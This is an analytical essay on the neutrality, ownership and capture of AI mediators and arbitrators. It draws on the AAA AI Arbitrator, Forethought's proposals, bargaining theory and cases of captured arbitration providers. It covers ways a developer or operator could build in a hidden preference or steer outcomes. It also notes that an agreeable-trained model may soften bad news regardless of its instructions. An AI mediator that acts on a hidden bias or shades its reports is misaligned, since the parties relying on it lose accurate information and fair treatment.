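# Neutrality, ownership and capture of AI mediators and arbitrators

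## AI mediators and arbitrators, and who stands behind them

Mediation and arbitration both bring a third party into a negotiation or dispute. A mediator helps the parties reach an agreement but cannot impose one, so a party that dislikes the terms can walk away. An arbitrator makes a decision, called an award, which the parties have agreed in advance to accept as binding. Businesses use both as alternatives to court, and states use both in their dealings with each other.

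AI systems have begun to do parts of the work of mediators and arbitrators. They can also act as delegates, which negotiate for one party and are supposed to take its side. A mediator or an arbitrator is supposed to be neutral, so it matters who built the system, who pays for it and who can change it.

The platform is the whole mediation or arbitration service, made up of the model, its instructions, hosting, rules, staff and records. The operator is the organisation that runs the platform day to day and can change its settings. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator and developer may be separate organisations with different interests.

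An impartial arbitrator has no preference between the parties in the case. An independent one has no financial, political or legal tie through which a party could exert pressure. An arbitrator can have one quality without the other. Someone who once worked for the claimant may still judge the case fairly, and someone with no ties to either party may be prejudiced against one of them. With a human arbitrator, both qualities belong to the same person. An AI model owns no shares and has no job to lose, so its independence depends on the companies and people around it. Evidence about its impartiality has to come from its output.

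An institution is captured when it is meant to serve all parties but regularly serves its owner, an outside power or only one of the parties. A single lopsided award is weak evidence of capture, since one side may have had the better case.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) illustrates what an AI mediator does in practice. In its experiment, 164 people played the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey bought online, and a language model played the buyer. The buyer wanted a refund, each side had posted a bad review of the other, and apologies were also up for negotiation. Some disputes had no mediator, some had a human mediator from the same crowd-work site as the sellers, and some had an AI mediator made of two models. After each message, the smaller model rated from one to ten whether to step in, and if the score was above seven, the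 larger model wrote a message.

Much of a mediator's work is finding trades that benefit both sides. Here the mediator, human or AI, could see each side's priorities, expressed as 100 points divided among the issues. The buyer put 57 points on the refund and 14 on keeping its own review up. A seller who cares more about that review than about the money can therefore offer a refund in exchange for the review's removal, and both gain.

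The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than human mediators did, and they suggested more trade-offs. They may also have produced better deals in the disputes with the most room for improvement, but that result was only marginally significant. The human mediators were novices, the stakes were a few dollars, and one disputant in every pair was a machine. The AI's neutrality came from a prompt telling it to act neutral, and neither research question concerned favouritism.

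### A working system: the AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body that administers arbitrations in the United States, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first of its kind at a major arbitral institution. The AAA developed it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*). It was trained on the AAA's own past construction awards, more than 1,500 by Mayer Brown's count, and experts labelled further examples to refine it.

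Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a claimant starts a case online by filing a short account of the dispute, the remedy it wants and a copy of the arbitration agreement. It pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it declines, the AAA refunds the money, and the case moves to the ordinary procedure if the contract already calls for AAA arbitration. If it agrees, both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and finalises.

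The parties then file written submissions. The claimant has ten business days to file, the respondent has ten to answer, and the claimant has ten to reply. The respondent gets ten more if it has filed a counterclaim. There is no hearing, and the AI and the human may consider only what the parties have put into these submissions.

The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties can correct or comment on the summaries. It also produces a timeline and a list of the main issues for their comments. The AI then analyses each key issue, and the human arbitrator can give it feedback on the analyses. Next, it drafts an award, which may include damages and costs, with brief reasons. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties see neither the issue analyses nor the draft award.

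The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and signs the final award. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Without a counterclaim or an extension, the stages take at most 45 business days plus the comment period. After the award, a party can ask for clerical and arithmetic errors to be corrected, but not for the merits to be reconsidered, and the winner can ask a court to enter the award as a judgment. The parties may agree at the start that the award will be advisory only.

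Under the rules, the AI selects the human who will review its work from the AAA's national roster. That person must disclose any bias, any interest in the outcome and any relationship with a party. If a party objects on such grounds, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the AI picks another. The rules contain no procedure for objecting to the AI. Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine* says the same of the Resolution Simulator, a sister product that gives a single party a non-binding forecast of how its case might come out. A party can challenge a human neutral for partiality or lack of independence, it says, but has no equivalent way to challenge an AI output.

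The AAA says a human always decides the outcome. This is formally correct, but the human starts from a complete draft, with reasons and possibly a sum of money, and has about a week. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, could make arbitrators reviewers of drafts instead of independent judges of the case. This concern rests on general behavioural research, not on data from this system. The parties cannot check whether arbitrators are deferring to the drafts, because they never see what the human changed. The AAA presumably could, and figures on how often and how far final awards depart from the drafts would be strong evidence of how much the AI decides. Courts may come to want such figures too, now that a Canadian decision has set aside an award for overreliance on AI (discussed in Law360's *AI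 Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*).

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) began using its AI arbitration system for two-party construction cases that need only documents, and its *AI Arbitration Explained* still gave that as the scope in July 2026. The article ruled out disputes that are complex, involve several parties or large sums, or depend on witness testimony. The AAA was then planning to extend the system to more case types and practice areas.

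Uptake has been slow. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the AAA's AI arbitrator had not issued any awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026), published the same month, reports that many lawyers did not want to be the first to try it. The AAA advertises construction cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but its product page doesn't say how many cases those percentages are based on. Quinn Emanuel's article gave much the same figures while reporting no awards, so they probably began as projections, and anyone choosing a system should ask for the case count.

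### Forethought's sketches of what could follow

The AAA's design tightly restricts the AI. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, describes a much more ambitious version. It contains design proposals and judgements about their feasibility, but no experiments.

In Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation, each party tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates then communicate through a neutral mediating system, which receives private information from each side without passing it on, searches for a deal that all the parties would be happy with, and sends back a proposal. A trusted third party runs the mediator. Forethought suggests that for higher stakes, the mediator might instead be cryptographically secure, with code that anyone can inspect.

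Parties have a reason to lie even to a mediator that keeps their information secret. Suppose a seller would accept no less than $40 and a buyer would pay no more than $60. These limits are their reservation values. A mediator that knows both might propose $50. A seller who expects this can report $50 instead of $40, which raises the proposal to $55. If the buyer also lies and reports $45, the mediator finds no overlap, and the two lose a deal they both wanted. Forethought notes that, because of impossibility theorems, no design can entirely remove the incentive to lie without giving up many good deals. The realistic aim is a system in which lying seldom benefits a party, or benefits it only a little.

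In the arbitration sketch, an AI adjudicator reads the contract before any dispute arises, extracts the key terms and has the parties confirm its interpretation. When a dispute arises, the adjudicator collects documents and transaction logs and offers each side an interview. It models the case from several standpoints, including legal precedent and ordinary morality, simulates a debate between them where they disagree, and then gives a judgment with detailed reasons. It might also carry out the judgment by releasing money held in escrow. A losing party could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for human auditors, and could eventually go to court.

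Forethought's sketch gives the platform a good deal of the power that people hold in the AAA's procedure. Its system would investigate disputes, whereas the AAA's reads what the parties submit. A human signs every AAA award, but in Forethought's sketch humans are involved mainly in appeals and in audits of a sample of cases.

Forethought thinks current language models can already manage basic versions of most of these steps, but it sees three obstacles to the full version. It doubts the models' judgement in high-stakes cases, and it says they cannot yet handle conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world. The full version would have to be verifiably neutral, with "a level of fairness and neutrality which isn't attainable today". Forethought also says the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not yet possible.

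Verifying that the AI is neutral is the hard part. A system could treat both sides fairly without either being able to confirm it, and a party with much to lose has little reason to be bound by a system it can't check. Forethought proposes starting with low-stakes disputes, and also warns that such tools could help companies collude. It suggests a test that almost any institution could afford, in which an AI gets the full file of a real arbitration and reaches its own conclusion, but only the human arbitrator's decision counts.

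### Two states, and the places where someone could tilt the result

The stakes would be higher if two rival powers, State A and State B, wanted to cap the number of arithmetic operations in an AI training run, the long computation that produces a new model. An AI mediator would help them draft terms that set the cap, define what counts as one run, and specify what each side may inspect. An AI arbitrator would then decide alleged breaches. For instance, State A might claim that a data centre in State B split one large run into two to stay under the cap.

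No AI mediator or arbitrator yet serves rival great powers. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses do, though it sees very high-stakes uses for them in diplomacy.

A biased award in a construction case makes the wrong firm pay, but the damage between these two states could be much harder to undo. If the mediator leaks the highest cap that State A would accept, State B can hold out for that number. If the arbitrator is biased towards State B, State B can train larger models while State A keeps to the agreement. Either state, or an outsider, could try to cause such a leak or bias at any of the following points.

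- Owner: whoever owns the platform can replace the people who run it, sell it or close it.
- Funder: a state or company that pays most of the budget can threaten to stop paying.
- Developer: the company that trained the model chose its data and methods, and could have built in a preference that nobody else knows about.
- Instructions: the operator writes the prompts and limits what the model may consult, as the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* describes for the AI Arbitrator.
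- Evidence supplied: a party can forge records, or leave out the ones that hurt it.
- Hosting: whoever controls the computers may be able to read confidential submissions, swap the model or cut off one side.
- Updates: the operator can change the system between one case and the next, as when the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026) updates for January added a new reply for respondents with counterclaims.
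- Enforcement: an award matters only if somebody carries it out, and that somebody may do so for one side and not the other.

The AAA holds most of these powers over the AI Arbitrator. It runs the platform, keeps the roster of human arbitrators and may step in to direct the AI during a case. Its rules give it sole authority to interpret them, and the parties agree that it cannot be held liable for any act or omission in connection with the arbitration. Two firms arguing over a building contract may reasonably accept these terms because the sums are modest, either firm can refuse the process, and the courts handle enforcement. No court would have the power to make State A or State B comply, and neither state would want an operator that the other could pressure.

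## Deciding what kind of neutrality to require

An operator can tell an AI mediator to be neutral, as Hale and Gratch did in their prompt, but "neutral" has several meanings. It can mean equal treatment in procedure, with both sides getting the same time, rules and access to the mediator. It can mean equal gains from the deal. It can also mean that the mediator seeks the largest total benefit, regardless of who receives it. These standards often lead to different deals, so whoever sets up the platform has to choose between them.

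Human mediators face the same problem. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson, 2013) describes it in civil wars, where a government usually faces a weaker rebel group. Treating both sides equally can undermine the rebels in the talks, but helping them catch up looks like taking their side. In Sri Lanka, Norway supported the Tamil Tigers' peace infrastructure. Svensson considers this support necessary for transforming the conflict, but it made Norway seem partial to the Tigers.

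### A ban that helps only one side

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) illustrates the conflict with a small numerical example. Two players each send an AI delegate to bargain over a contract. Each player chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one, and Player 2 can also buy a tool that supplies market prices. The payoffs are invented and are net of what each player spends on its delegate.

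With no mediator, both players choose the cheap model and Player 2 buys the tool, because those choices give each player the highest payoff whatever the other does. Now suppose the platform bans the tool.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator: cheap models, Player 2 has the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Tool banned: cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Tool banned and expensive models required | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

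The ban raises the total because the tool costs 0.91 and adds only 0.24 to the value of the contract. Player 2 buys it anyway because it raises Player 2's share of that value from 45% to about 53%. The ban saves the difference of 0.67, and Player 1 gets all of it, plus 0.05 from Player 2.

The ban applies to everyone, so it looks like equal treatment, although only one player had the tool. It also gives the highest total of any combination in the example. But it fails badly on equal gains, and Player 2 would have done slightly better without a mediator. To leave no one worse off, the mediator would also have to require the expensive models. Nearly all the gain would then go to Player 2, and each player would be tempted to switch back to the cheap model, so somebody would have to enforce the rule.

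A side payment would solve this. If Player 1 gave Player 2 about 0.39 after the ban, each would end up with roughly 4.24 and the total would still be 8.47. Companies can usually compensate each other with money, but this is harder for State A and State B unless they can add other issues to the deal. Madmon and Tennenholtz recognise the fairness problem and suggest requiring that no party loses, or penalising large losses to any one party.

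### How a mediator can steer the result

A ban restricts the parties' options. The same paper describes three other levers: payments, recommendations and control over information.

Suppose the two delegates, Player 1 and Player 2, each choose whether to communicate in ordinary language or a structured protocol. If both use ordinary language, Player 1 gets 5 and Player 2 gets 3. If both use the protocol, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose different formats, each loses 2. The mediator promises each player a bonus of 8 for using ordinary language when the other uses the protocol. Each player now does best by using ordinary language, whatever the other does, so both use it and the mediator never has to pay the bonus.

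The total is 8, the most the players can get. But the opposite promise would have led both players to the protocol, with the 5 going to Player 2. A mediator that can make credible promises can therefore pick the winner without spending anything, and its accounts would show no payment to either side.

The mediator could instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to both. Neither player gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, and each gets 4 on average. The players have equal prospects before the toss, but one ends up with more than the other. For companies that deal with each other every week, the difference may even out, but a state signing a single treaty may care more about the result than the odds.

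Control over information matters when the mediator knows something the parties don't. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's version, the mediator commits in advance to a rule for what to tell each party. The rule can serve the parties' total benefit or the mediator's own goals. This may be the hardest form of control to detect, since a party can't easily notice a fact the mediator left out.

The paper also applies these ideas to average payoffs from bargaining between 13 language models. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised their calculated total payoff by about 11%, but only if one older Gemini model was excluded, because including it made a worse outcome possible. Recommending particular pairs of models, with small vouchers for following the advice, raised the total by about 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers. These figures are calculated from existing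 data, and the models are now old. The Gemini restriction also shows how a rule that benefits the two parties together can give all the business to one developer.

### Kydd's case for a partial mediator

A mediator's influence depends largely on whether the parties believe it. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a party sometimes has good reason to disbelieve a neutral mediator and trust one on its side.

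In Kydd's model, two players divide something valuable, such as territory. Player 1 is content with the current division, but Player 2 might prefer to fight. Player 1 doesn't know how costly a fight would be for Player 2, but the mediator has some independent, imperfect information about it. The mediator speaks to Player 1, who then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

1. Player 1 offers more if it thinks Player 2 is ready to fight.
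2. A bigger offer makes a fight less likely, however tough Player 2 really is.
3. A mediator that only wants peace therefore has a reason to say that Player 2 will fight, even when it thinks Player 2 would back down.
4. Player 1 knows this and ignores the warning, including when it is true.
5. A mediator that shares Player 1's interests doesn't want it to give away more than it must. It would say so if Player 2 seemed weak, so Player 1 can take its warnings seriously.

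The values in Kydd's figures give an idea of how strongly a mediator is tempted to lie. Suppose the mediator's information suggests that Player 2 is weak. The model implies that an honest report leads to a fight 20% of the time, while a false warning, if Player 1 believes it, cuts the risk to about 3%. To prefer honesty, the mediator has to care about Player 1's share at least 78% as much as Player 1 does. Above about 138%, the mediator is too partial and would play down real threats, because it would rather risk a fight than see Player 1 make a concession.

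Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but the leader didn't believe it, and Kydd attributes this to Haig's sympathy for Britain. In 1999 a Russian envoy went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia, and Russian officials warned the Serbian president, Slobodan Milosevic, that a ground invasion was a serious possibility. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms, which Kydd explains by the fact that Serbia regarded Russia as a friend.

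These cases are weaker support than they first appear. Haig was partial to the other side, so his failure is little evidence about neutral mediators. Kydd also cites a scholar who thinks that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and that the invasion threat wasn't important. And the model covers only one of a mediator's jobs, passing on information about how determined the other side is, and leaves out proposing terms and offering rewards.

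### Replies and evidence from human mediators

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. He bases this on a game-theoretic model and a statistical analysis of conflicts. The two papers disagree partly because they define bias differently.

Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, also argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and offers qualitative evidence in support. He adds that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators. If so, comparing success rates across past mediations can mislead, because they are a skewed sample. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper, argues that parties will accept a mediator whose bias is not too strong, and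 that such a mediator can be as effective as an unbiased one.

In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010), Fey and Ramsay think the mediator's source of information matters more than its bias. In their example, war is equally likely to cost Country 2 0.1 or 0.5 of the prize, and only Country 2 knows which. Country 1 can make a generous offer that Country 2 would always accept, or a tougher one that Country 2 would accept only if its cost of war were high. The tougher offer is worth more to Country 1 on average, so Country 1 chooses it and runs a 50% risk of war.

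A mediator that knew Country 2's cost could prevent the war. But if that cost is high, Country 2 gets an offer worth 0.4 more when Country 1 thinks it is low, so Country 2 has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to Country 1. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that if the hidden information concerns each side's own costs or resolve, and either side can always choose to fight, a mediator that knows only what the parties tell it can't achieve anything that direct talks couldn't. This holds whatever the mediator's preferences are.

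Their evidence for this is suggestive but not decisive:

- They cite work by Burcu Savun, who estimated how much mediators knew from their diplomatic, trade and alliance ties to the disputants. The predicted chance of success was 1.4% for mediators with no such information and 39.7% for those with a lot. The same ties could give a mediator leverage as well as knowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate information.
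- They reanalysed data on 688 disputes. Arbitration and efforts to get negotiations started had a significant association with disputes ending, while acting as a go-between did not. The go-between estimate was very imprecise, though, so the data don't rule out a real benefit.
- They also cite an experiment in which 212 students played out a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Only mediators with rewards and punishments to offer improved the value of the outcome. However, mediators who just relayed messages also made agreement more likely, which fits the theory less well.

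Other studies find advantages for biased mediators in civil wars. Using data from 1989 to 2003, Svensson found that mediators biased towards the government were particularly effective at producing settlements. He argues that governments fear rebels will exploit a deal, and that a mediator on the government's side eases this fear. Biased mediators also produced more agreements with power-sharing and security guarantees. Mediators on the government's side tended to secure amnesties for it, which may make peace easier but can let human-rights abusers go free.

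A mediator with ties to both sides may be better than one with ties to neither. *Leanings and Dealings*, a study of civil-war mediation by international organisations from 1975 to 2004, found that organisations whose members backed both sides did better than those whose members were disinterested. It also found that trade leverage helped.

Nobody assigns mediators to wars at random, so we can't tell from these statistics whether partiality itself helps. They also transfer poorly to AI, because Svensson's biased mediators succeed partly by protecting their own side and getting it to honour a deal, and an AI mediator has no troops or aid budget to do this with. Kydd's argument is more relevant to AI because it depends only on whether a listener has reason to believe what the mediator says.

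### Would parties believe an AI whose instructions they can read?

None of these papers covers a mediator whose instructions the parties can inspect, so what follows is an inference. Kydd's peace-loving mediator loses credibility because it is free to lie whenever lying would help keep the peace. If both states could confirm that an AI mediator always reports its honest assessment, State A would have a reason to believe its warning about State B even if the mediator weren't on State A's side.

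A fixed program could also keep promises that a human would find hard to keep. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, model two sides that may each be strong or weak and privately tell the mediator which. If both claim to be strong, the mediator sometimes quits, and they go to war. This risk deters weak sides from posing as strong ones. When a strong side faces a weak one, the mediator sometimes proposes a bigger share for the strong side and sometimes an equal split. A strong side offered an equal split therefore can't tell whether its opponent is weak, and accepts.

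In this model, a mediator that can only recommend prevents as many wars as an arbitrator that can enforce its decisions. The result differs from Fey and Ramsay's because the hidden information is about who would win, not just how much fighting would harm each side. The result is encouraging for two states that no court can compel, but it depends on the mediator being willing to let talks fail. Kydd had already objected to models of this type on the ground that their mediator "is really an automaton". A real mediator who wants peace wouldn't deliberately let talks fail after hearing enough to save them, but an AI mediator could be close to an automaton.

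A mediator may not follow its written instructions. A model trained to be agreeable, for example, may soften bad news whatever its prompt says. The parties also need evidence that the version they inspected is the one running. If the operator can overrule the mediator when talks are about to collapse, both sides will expect it to do so, and the original problem returns.

The mediator also needs independent evidence, such as satellite images or power records. If all its information about State B's resolve comes from State B, Fey and Ramsay's result applies even if the mediator is programmed to report truthfully. Whoever supplied the independent evidence would gain influence over the talks.

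Credibility doesn't guarantee peace either. Kydd expects credible mediation to reduce conflict, but with the values in his figures, the overall risk of a fight is 12.5% with or without an honest mediator. With the mediator, Player 1 makes smaller offers when Player 2 is probably weak and larger ones when it is probably tough, and the effects on risk cancel out. Player 1 does a little better on average than it would without the mediator.

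### The price of honest bargaining

A 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite underlies Forethought's point that fully removing the incentive to lie means giving up good deals. They proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own reservation value, and either value could be higher, no procedure can at once complete every worthwhile trade, give both sides a reason to be honest, leave both willing to take part and run without outside money.

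Suppose each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. The buyer values the item more than the seller does half the time. The average possible gain is 1/6, with the other cases counted as zero.

One way to get all the gains from trade is to charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's. If the seller's limit is $40 and the buyer's is $60, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $60. Neither can get a better price by lying, because its report affects only whether it trades. But somebody has to provide the $20 difference. With values between 0 and 1, the subsidy averages 1/6, as much as the trades are worth, and no fully efficient procedure can work with less.

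Without a subsidy, the best scheme allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This yields an average gain of 9/64, or about 84% of the possible 1/6. The scheme gives up the least valuable deals, but there are many of them, so trades happen 28% of the time instead of 50%. The mediator has to promise to turn down some deals that it knows would benefit both sides, and a fixed program may keep this promise, too, more reliably than a person.

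Paying the subsidy would rescue those deals, but it would also give the sponsor leverage over the platform's rules. The buyer and seller could also collude to cheat the sponsor. If the buyer reports $100 and the seller reports $0, the buyer pays nothing and the seller receives $100 from the sponsor. The exact figures apply only to this simple case, and a negotiation over several issues could lose more or less. Still, for rival states, losing some marginal deals is probably safer than depending on a sponsor with its own interests.

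### What to require of a mediator and an arbitrator

Parties can reject a mediator's proposal, so they can live with some partiality as long as they know about it. Refusal is only a partial safeguard, because a deal can be better than nothing for both sides and still heavily favour one. The agreement that appoints an AI mediator should therefore settle these points:

- **Its goal.** A sensible default is that no party should end up worse off than without a deal, and that the mediator then looks for the largest total gain, using side payments to share it where possible.
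- **What it may say.** It may keep confidences, but it must not make false statements about the other side, even to save the talks.
- **Its levers.** Both sides should know about every restriction, payment and promise, including promises that never cost anything.
- **When it stops.** The parties should fix the conditions for ending talks before they submit any private information, and the operator should have no power to waive them.

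An arbitrator needs a stricter standard, because the losing side can't refuse the award. Kydd's argument doesn't justify a biased arbitrator, since the award holds whether or not the loser believes the arbitrator. Both parties should have the same opportunity to present evidence and answer the other side's, and the arbitrator should be impartial and independent of both.

The arbitrator should also decide according to the agreement rather than who gains. Suppose State B did split a training run to evade the cap. A compromise between the two states would reward the breach. An arbitrator that maximised total benefit might excuse it completely, if State B gained more from the extra computation than State A lost.

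If one platform offers both mediation and arbitration, the arbitrator should have no access to what the parties told the mediator. A state that expects the arbitrator to learn its reservation value has a strong reason to withhold it from the mediator.

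## Choosing who owns, funds and governs the platform

The agreement that appoints a mediator or arbitrator can set a good standard of neutrality, but somebody still has to own the platform, pay for it and appoint the people who run it. Different parties can hold these three powers. For example, a foundation might own the platform, users might fund it through fees, and two governments might appoint its board. A party can therefore control a platform it doesn't own by supplying most of its income or choosing its managers.

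There is little or no evidence comparing AI mediators or arbitrators under different owners. The closest evidence comes from human arbitration, a company that sold encryption machines to governments, and a tribunal that two hostile states set up together.

### Commercial firms and their biggest clients

A commercial firm can raise money quickly, and competition pushes it to keep its prices down. The best argument for commercial AI arbitrators such as Arbitrus is that they also have a reason to be fair when both sides have to agree on the platform, because a firm known for favouring buyers would lose the sellers.

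The argument fails when one side chooses for both. A bank that puts an arbitration clause in its credit card contracts picks the forum for all its customers, few of whom will ever have more than one case there. The bank is a repeat player, meaning it uses the forum often, learns how it works and matters to its income. The bank, unlike its customers, can name another forum in next year's contracts if it dislikes the awards.

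The National Arbitration Forum was the largest arbitrator of consumer debts in the United States when Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued it in July 2009 for consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising. The Forum had advertised that it was independent and "not affiliated with any party". In the Minnesota Attorney General's *Complaint*, Swanson alleged that this was false:

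- In June 2007, a group of funds called Agora paid $42 million for 40% of Forthright, the company that did the Forum's administrative work. The deal gave them the right to fill two of the five seats on Forthright's board.
- Agora was an offshoot of Accretive, a family of New York private equity funds. The same manager, J. Michael Cline, ran both.
- Accretive also held 68.7% of Axiant, a large debt collector. People connected with the debt-collection law firm Mann Bracken held the rest.
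- The Forum processed about 214,000 consumer debt claims in 2006. Mann Bracken and Wolpoff & Abramson, a firm that later merged with it, filed more than 125,000 of them, or 58%.
- The Forum helped creditors draft arbitration clauses and claims, and paid its sales staff commissions for getting clauses into contracts.

If this is right, overlapping investors stood to gain both when a creditor filed a claim and when it collected. One Accretive manager put Forthright's share of the revenue left after paying the arbitrators at 95%. With 40% of Forthright, the Agora funds would have had a claim on about 38 cents of each dollar of that revenue, before Forthright's own costs.

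Swanson also quoted internal e-mails. In November 2006 a Forum executive, Michael Kelly, proposed investing through a new fund, with "no public information connecting Accretive" to it. He wanted a plan to unwind the deal if the shared ownership became "an acute issue". Cline and a colleague left Forthright's board in April 2008, around the time a reporter began asking about the investors.

No court tried these allegations. The Forum denied them, according to Ballard Spahr's *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business* (2009), and settled within a week. The Star Tribune's *State gets arbitrator to halt its work* (2009) reports that the Forum admitted no guilt. In a statement quoted in American Banker's *Minnesota Files Lawsuit Against Arbitration Company*, the Forum acknowledged that Forthright had many minority investors, including private equity funds, but said that none had any influence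 over the arbitration process.

The settlement led to a consent judgment, a court order that both sides had agreed to, which barred the Forum from consumer cases but didn't find that it had cheated anyone. In *Raheel Khan v. Dell Inc* (2012), a federal appeals court wrote that government investigations had revealed deceptive practices, but this was background to a different dispute and the court didn't test the evidence itself. Kelly gave other reasons for the Forum's exit. The Federalist Society's *National Arbitration Forum Settlement with Minnesota Attorney General* (2009) quotes him as saying that the costs of consumer arbitration "far exceed the revenue generated". The Forum continued to arbitrate internet domain-name disputes.

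The 2006 claims came before Accretive's June 2007 investment, so shared ownership can't have caused them. The figures show that the Forum already depended on a couple of law firms, which would have been a problem even without the investment.

*"Arbitration" or "Arbitrary"* (Bland, 2009), testimony to Congress by the consumer lawyer Paul Bland, gives an earlier example of this dependence. It reports that one bank, First USA, paid the Forum at least $5 million in fees between 1998 and 2000 and won 99.6% of its 50,000 collection cases there. The win rate is weak evidence of bias, because many debtors never respond to a claim. The Forum said lenders won 93.8% of debt cases in arbitration and over 96% in court. Bland objected that a court should still make a creditor prove the debt when the debtor doesn't respond, while the Forum's arbitrators routinely accepted the creditor's figure. Even if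 the awards were fair, the fees gave the Forum's managers a strong reason to keep First USA happy.

### Two court rulings on arbitration providers

A provider can also design its procedure around one client. Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, required ticket buyers to take their claims to New Era ADR, a new arbitration provider. According to CPR's *Live Nation-Ticketmaster's Online Mass Arbitration Program Is Tossed by the Ninth Circuit*, New Era set up the system for Live Nation and got most of its first-year revenue from the company. The rules allowed results from a few test cases to bind ticket buyers who had taken no part in them.

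In *Skot Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce the arrangement. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Holds Arbitration Agreement with Certain Mass Arbitration Protocols Unenforceable* (2024) reports that the court called the rules "dense, convoluted and internally contradictory". As a separate ground, the court held that the federal statute protecting arbitration agreements didn't cover this kind of procedure. The main ruling concerned the rules and how Ticketmaster imposed them, while one judge wrote separately about the conflict of interest. Live Nation asked the Supreme Court to review the decision in May 2025.

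In the other ruling, *Monster Energy Co. v. City Beverages, LLC* (2019), the Ninth Circuit set aside an arbitration award. Monster, a drinks company, had ended its contract with a distributor, and the arbitrator decided that Washington state law didn't protect the distributor. The arbitrator hadn't disclosed being a part-owner of JAMS, the company administering the case, and JAMS had administered 97 arbitrations for Monster in five years. The court held that these two facts together created a reasonable impression of bias. The distributor didn't have to prove that the arbitrator had actually favoured Monster.

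The dissenting judge pointed out that arbitrators who own no shares also have a reason to please repeat clients, since they want more cases. The criticism is fair, so disclosing ownership is not enough. With an AI arbitrator, the operator may want more of one party's business, and the developer may already have a large contract with that party. A disclosure duty written for human arbitrators would not cover either interest.

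### Non-profit institutions and AI developers

A non-profit has no shareholders expecting a profit from each case, so its managers can more easily turn away a client that wants special treatment. The AAA is the main example in AI arbitration. But a non-profit that pays its staff from fees can depend on a repeat player just as a company can, and one that relies on donations depends on its donors instead. An endowment would remove most of this dependence, but it would have to be large. With a payout of 4% a year, a platform that costs $10 million a year to run would need $250 million.

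An AI developer could run the platform itself. It knows the model's weaknesses better than any outside operator, can fix faults quickly and already has the computers. But this gives one organization too many powers. An independent operator can compare several models and drop one that performs badly, while a developer is unlikely to replace its own model with a competitor's.

Developers may also have a stake in the dispute. In the talks between State A and State B, a company that trains frontier models would gain or lose a great deal depending on the size of the cap and how a single run is defined. Such a company would be a poor choice to run the talks even if it favored neither state. The same goes for disputes over copyright, electricity or chip exports, where a developer may have interests on one side.

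### A single state, and the Crypto AG case

A state can fund a platform for decades, enforce awards through its courts, and offer rewards that a company can't. If its political system is open, journalists and legislators have some chance of uncovering abuse. Norway's role in Sri Lanka shows that parties sometimes accept a state as mediator. But a state has interests of its own, and the parties may not know which state they are dealing with.

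Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. Its customers didn't know that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, owned it. The Washington Post learned the details from both agencies' internal histories and published them in an investigation that the Daily Herald reprinted as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

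The two agencies bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the purchase behind shell companies and bearer shares, which require no owner's name in the registration documents. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. Crypto made secure machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for everybody else. The weakened machines' output looked random but repeated often enough for American codebreakers to find the pattern. At times, about 40% of the foreign government messages that US codebreakers read came from these machines. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

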